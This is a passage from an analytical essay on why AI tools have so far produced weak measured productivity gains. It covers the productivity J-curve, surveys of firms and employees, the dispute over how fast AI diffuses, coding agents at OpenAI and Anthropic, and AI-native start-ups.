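Returns that are weak now may grow later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth did not speed up until the mid-1990s. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for such delays. A new technology needs complementary investment, such as training staff and redesigning work. Company and national accounts record the wages paid for this investment but mostly leave out the value it creates.

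Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million a year. For two years, five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI, and the new procedures then raise output by 4%.

| Year | Output in the accounts | Value of the redesign work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $10.0m | – | $10.0m |
| 1 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m |
| 2 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m |
| 3 | $10.4m | – | $10.4m |

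In the accounts, productivity falls by 5% and then jumps by more than 9% in year 3, although it actually stayed level for two years and then rose by 4%. Official figures therefore understate productivity at first and overstate its growth later, producing a J-shaped curve. The firm gives up $1 million of output and gains $0.4 million a year from year 3, so it breaks even halfway through year 5. This differs from the learning dip, in which people actually get less done for a while.

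Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unrecorded US investment made alongside computer hardware and software would have put total factor productivity 15.9% above its official level by the end of 2017. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital that produced it.

There is some evidence of a J-curve for AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think that the work Danish employees put into integrating and overseeing chatbots resembles the bottom of one. MarketScale, a trade publication, describes a study by the research group MIT FutureTech in which S&P 500 firms moving towards deep integration of AI saw no immediate gain in profitability, and perhaps a dip, followed by an improvement. But the evidence for the improvement comes from only 11 firms that had integrated AI deeply, and they may have been unusually well run to begin with.

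A survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also points to a delay. They attribute a gap they call a productivity paradox to the time gains take to turn into revenue. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reported gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. Those results are more optimistic than the answers Yotzov and colleagues received.

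Yet Baslandze and colleagues also found that adoption was shallow at most firms and consisted mainly of subscriptions. The J-curve gives these firms little reason to wait for gains, because the later rise comes from investment in changes beyond buying licences. Without those changes, a firm's results may stay flat for as long as it keeps paying. The firm in the example has reason to wait for a later gain, but its accounts for years 1 and 2 would look the same if its new procedures turned out to be worthless.

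National statistics can't settle the matter yet. Peck reported in November 2026 that AI was not yet clearly visible in US productivity figures. This fits the executives' answers, since a gain of less than 0.3% over three years is under 0.1% a year, far too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the data. But the figures would look the same if AI never produced a larger gain. Company earnings are also inconclusive. *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank found a jump in AI spending had not brought a corresponding rise in earnings, but firms pay for AI before they can benefit from it.

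### Other reasons for weak returns

The Alibaba assistant helped agents diagnose problems and word their replies, but the company's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. An agent who understood a complaint sooner still couldn't offer the customer anything new. This is probably why using the assistant improved ratings but had no effect on the employer's most expensive problem, the number of customers who came back with the same complaint.

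Identifying the problem took about 36 of the 466 seconds in an average chat. Even if AI had made that step instantaneous and the rest of the process had stayed the same, chats would have become only 8% shorter. Similarly, Brian Elliott, a workplace adviser, told Axios that AI has made it faster to write code but not to work out what to do with it.

BCG's survey seems to support this explanation. Among people at companies that had redesigned processes or built new products around AI, 67% saw a measurable business improvement, compared with 43% at companies that had only handed out tools. But companies that redesign their work may be better managed in general, and BCG sells advice on redesigning companies. Respondents also judged both the redesign and the improvement themselves, so those enthusiastic about AI may have overstated both.

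**Security and liability.** Some firms could use AI more but have decided not to. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Axios that banks worry about hacks and about having to pay if an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want. He said firms that might be liable are stopping the work altogether. Employees have no part in such decisions, so even keen ones will find the tool blocked. There seem to be no figures on how much value firms forgo this way.

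In BCG's survey, 52% of people said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output. As with workslop, this extra work may fall to a colleague, so adding up users' own estimates of their savings can overstate the total time saved.

**The price of AI.** One executive at a dinner that Axios attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the firm had got for it. Another Axios article repeats a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called concern over cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. High prices can wipe out realised value, but they can't explain why 89% of executives saw no change in sales per employee, because that measure doesn't include the price of tools.

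**Gains that go to customers.** Suppose one law firm uses AI to draft contracts in 20% less time. It can charge the old fee and keep the difference. Once its rivals can do the same, clients will push for lower fees and eventually get most of the gain. This would be consistent with flat profit margins and flat revenue per worker, since each contract now brings in less money. However, the executives' survey defined productivity as the *volume* of sales per employee, which should rise even when prices fall. Unless executives were thinking of revenue when they answered, lower prices can't account for most of the 89%. At Alibaba, customers got part of the benefit through quicker and better-rated service, but prices did not fall.

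### How much of this is low motivation?

If reluctant employees were the main reason for weak returns, firms would do well from the employees who use AI but lose out because too few do. Measuring firms' gains from users alone would therefore test this explanation.

The Alibaba trial gives the clearest answer, because the company chose at random who got the assistant. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, while using it shortened them by 4.1%. On the generous assumption that the assistant would have worked equally well in every chat, the company lost almost three-quarters of the possible gain in speed because agents often chose not to use it. Low use made no difference to repeat contacts, since using the assistant had about zero effect on them. Motivation does not explain all of the lost speed, because agents also used the assistant less when they were handling more chats at once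 and when its diagnosis was less likely to be right.

Danish workplaces that encouraged, equipped and trained their staff to use AI had far more daily users than other workplaces, but by the end of 2024 their total hours and wage bills had not changed. This is good evidence that greater use of the tools would not have cut employers' labour costs. It doesn't show whether these workplaces produced more, and newer tools might have a bigger effect.

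In BCG's comparison of regular AI users, 80% reported a measurable impact on the business where the company's AI strategy was clear but access to tools was limited, compared with 60% where access was good but the strategy was unclear. Reluctance to start using AI can't explain this difference, since they all already used it. BCG's definition of a clear strategy includes guidelines on what to do with saved time, which fits the idea that the gain is often lost after employees have done their part. As in BCG's other comparisons, a weakness is that the impact figures are employees' opinions, not company accounts.

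The best case for blaming low use comes from differences between departments. Paul Cheek, the MIT lecturer who co-founded the AIDE Institute, told Fortune that uneven adoption is a bigger obstacle than individual productivity. He said engineering and product teams use AI heavily, while human resources, legal and finance lag behind and hold everyone up. A minority of non-users could plausibly cancel the majority's gains this way, but Cheek gave no figures, and a legal department may be slow because of liability rather than dislike of new tools. Anthropic's filing for a public share offering also lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. However, Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in blaming its customers' habits, and the phrase covers executives as well as their staff.

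More use does not always bring more value. At the Chinese medical-device company, sales rose in the branches that halved their quota of queries.

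## Will more capable AI shorten the lag?

Much of the evidence on why employees hold back concerns the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, and AI companies have released much better models since. If people held back because the tools were poor, adoption should speed up as the tools improve, but better tools will help much less if the delay comes from how long people and organisations take to change.

### The dispute over speed

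The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They separate the development of AI methods, the applications companies build on them and people's adoption of those applications, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A lab can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to find the right tasks, train its staff and satisfy its regulators.

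They held to this view through another year and a half of rapid progress. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organisations change limits AI's effect on society more than the speed at which capabilities improve. They attribute the opposite view to many chief executives of AI companies, and link to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an example.

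The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in two 2025 essays that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse for the models' missing abilities. In his account, firms outside software got little value from AI because models could not do what a person does in a job, such as learn from feedback over several months. He argued that a system that could work like a new colleague would spread very quickly because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes. Companies already take the risk of hiring strangers, so he saw no reason for them to turn down an AI worker that had proved itself elsewhere.

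Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the models of 2025 to change most workplaces slowly, but they disagree about what would happen once a much better model arrived. If Patel is right, a firm disappointed with AI may do well to wait for a better model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the firm would still need years to reorganise after the model came out.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain why they expect this. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI shortens the middle layer, and they argue that better models alone will not automate the other two. Suppose a change to a program takes ten days: three to decide what to build, four to write the code, and three to test it with users, get approval and release it. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the change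 takes 6.4 days, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 6.

The argument depends on whether AI stays in the middle layer. A system that could interview users, notice that they had asked for the wrong thing and get the change approved would shorten the other six days too. That is roughly what Patel means by a colleague. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind slow timelines, discusses whether companies can develop such a system in the lab at all. If AI has to learn the unwritten rules of a job by doing it, firms that are slow to adopt it will also slow its improvement.

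In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves. He still did not expect any single lab achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

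Survey data so far fit the slow view better. Models improved greatly between mid-2025 and August 2026, but regular use in Gallup's surveys rose steadily, without a jump. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel describes people taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. However, Chatterji and colleagues found that growth in the use of ChatGPT Enterprise sped up in early 2026, and better models are one possible reason. Better tools may so far have deepened use among habitual users more than they have created new users.

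### What an agent changes

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent opens files, runs programs and returns finished work such as a spreadsheet or working code. The two overlap, however. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that 60% of exchanges with Codex, the company's agent, involved an outside tool, but so did 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT.

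Using an agent takes less skill at writing prompts than using a chatbot. An accountant has to paste her figures into a chatbot and explain what they are, whereas an agent with access to her folders can look for them. This removes some of the explaining that frustrated the professionals Moss and colleagues interviewed. The accountant can also save the instructions for a recurring job in a file called a "skill" and share it with her colleagues. If one accountant works out how to get the month-end reconciliation right, the others may not need to spend 10 hours learning it.

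Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% by 11 June. They also argue that agents may spread faster than electric motors did, because new workflows are easy to try.

But someone still has to pick the task and check the result. Suppose a monthly report takes two hours by hand. With an agent, an employee spends 10 minutes describing the job and 20 minutes checking the draft, and one time in five the draft is so bad that she writes the report herself. The report then takes her 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 54 minutes on average. A better model that fails only one time in twenty cuts this to 36 minutes. Even with a model that never failed, the report would take her 30 minutes unless she also spent less time describing the job or checking the draft.

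Checking an agent's work less requires trust, and whoever decides to do so takes the blame for a mistake. A manager usually checks a new colleague's work less after a few months, partly because the colleague has a job to lose. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, and an update may change its behavior just as the manager has learned what it gets wrong. This difference, which Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out, is one reason some banks have held back even where the tools work.

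Permissions are another obstacle. An employee can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but she usually can't connect an agent to the payroll system, because the IT department has to set it up, the security team has to agree, and a manager has to decide which payments it may approve. More valuable agent work tends to involve more of these people. More capable AI may therefore shorten the time employees need to learn a tool but increase the work their employers must do before anyone can use it.

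### Software engineering as the leading case

Agents have spread fastest among programmers. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex two months later. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, doubling about every nine weeks. Johnston and colleagues point out that software work is digital, breaks into small pieces and produces results that people can check. Lawyers can't run a test on a memo the way programmers can on an agent's code.

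Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of OpenAI users in June 2026: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through their organisation, and OpenAI's staff.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran more than one agent at once | 36% | 33% | 89% |
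| Codex users who used a skill | 26% | 30% | 96% |

The first two rows cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, and the last two cover only people who used Codex in a given week. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. They conclude that adoption also depends on context, such as access to the right files, what managers expect and how the firm reviews work.

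This is good evidence that model quality is only part of the explanation, but the groups differ in other ways. People with personal accounts often want a recipe or a holiday plan, which doesn't require an agent. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product, understand it unusually well and work for the company that sells it. Some people in the middle group may have lacked permission to use Codex, so the 17.3% does not measure how many employees turned it down.

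In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers had already moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, but staff in functions such as legal and recruiting barely used it. Codex accounted for about 20% of the text these functions generated by early April, and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, and the product was also improving, so either could have caused the change. Still, once the support or the product was good enough, people who are not programmers changed how they worked within weeks.

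Other organisations are well behind OpenAI. Codex generated only 1.9% of the average legal user's text and 26.8% of the average engineer's, although the engineers' share had quintupled since January. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's use looked much like this in the second half of 2025, which puts its customers roughly six months to a year behind. That would be a very short lag by historical standards if the customers catch up, but they may not, since few of them have OpenAI's reasons to try.

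Engineers who use agents heavily have had to learn skills closer to management than to programming. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees had started building tools to keep track of the agents instead. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of staff's Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

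Agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. In an hour-long session, the agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session to 54 minutes, while doubling the person's response speed would shorten it to 36. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) notes that the study that reported the waiting time does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, so the waiting is a problem only if it delays work that somebody needs. Hochstein also connects the findings to research on automation since the 1980s, which found that automation tends to change the kind of work people do, not simply reduce the amount.

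Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose at Anthropic, which produced more code per employee, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also grew as they adopted new tools, so better hiring can't explain the whole increase. But some of the growth may have come from employees gaining experience and from soaring demand for the product, which makes sales easier to close. In the study, engineers made five times as many commits (saved code changes) in August as six months before. Commits are a poor measure of value, though, because an agent can easily split its work into many small ones.

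*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang cited by Johnston and colleagues, found that large gains on individual coding tasks may only partly reach the finished product, because the human steps that follow hold it up. This is the sandwich that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. METR's trials with developers did not produce a reliable estimate for newer tools. Programmers have shown that a profession can adopt agents within about a year, but there is no good measurement yet of how much more their firms produce as a result.

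### Do new firms skip the lag?

A new firm has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory had no drive shafts to remove. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether start-ups built around AI are organised differently from other start-ups of the same age in the same industry. Their sample included companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, and other US start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

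The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees, and their hierarchies were half a level flatter. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors still valued the two kinds of firm about equally. For example, if an ordinary start-up with 40 employees is worth $60 million, its AI-native equivalent would have 30 employees and about the same value, or $2 million per employee instead of $1.5 million.

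A valuation is an investor's guess about future profits, and investors have been very keen on AI, so some of the value per employee may reflect enthusiasm rather than output. Headcount also leaves out what these firms spend on AI. *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026), an analysis from Carta, whose software start-ups use to manage their shares, found that AI-native companies were growing with fewer people but spending as much as ever or more, because money that once went on salaries now went on tokens.

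Kim and Koning also found that these firms stayed small mainly by building AI into what they sell, rather than by using AI tools in existing work. A start-up that sells contract-review software needs few lawyers, whether or not its employees like using chatbots. An established law firm can't copy this by giving its employees AI licences, because it would have to change what it sells.

The lag may also be shorter in AI-native firms because people who dislike AI are unlikely to apply to them, so the founders seldom have to persuade anyone. Kim and Koning did not measure employees' attitudes, but if so, their results would be little help to established employers trying to win over existing staff. New firms could still speed up adoption across an economy by taking business from old ones, even if reluctant employees never changed their minds. For that to happen soon, the start-ups would have to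 grow very quickly, because most people work for established firms.

### How AI companies explain the delay

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering refers to "natural resistance to change," as Peck reported. On this point the company agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but Turner (2026) notes in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* that its other claims are much bolder. The filing predicts that AI will profoundly accelerate medicine and may cure cancer.

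The line is weak evidence about how much resistance there is, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming its customers and a legal reason to mention every obstacle it can think of, since investors may sue over a risk that a prospectus left out. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes roughly 90 pages of risk factors, which also include faults on Anthropic's side, such as made-up answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models that customers' workflows depend on.

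Resistance has not stopped customers from buying. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic compares this with the more than $40 trillion of value that it says knowledge workers create each year. At the rate of early 2026, its revenue is less than 0.1% of that sum. This percentage could exaggerate both the remaining opportunity and the lag because, as Lorica points out, the $40 trillion is not the revenue available to AI companies. Employers would not pay as much for a tool as the work is worth.

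The filing contains one sign that agents are spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and it was adopted faster in its early months than Claude Code was in its own. But Cowork had an easier start because Anthropic had far more customers by then. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user who doesn't write code. Under the assumptions in the licence example, a user covers $75 by saving just over three hours a month, so price is unlikely to be holding most offices back.

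*Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring, which should reassure current employees more than people looking for their first job. Anthropic interviewed only its own paying customers, so the sample left out firms that had tried AI and given up.
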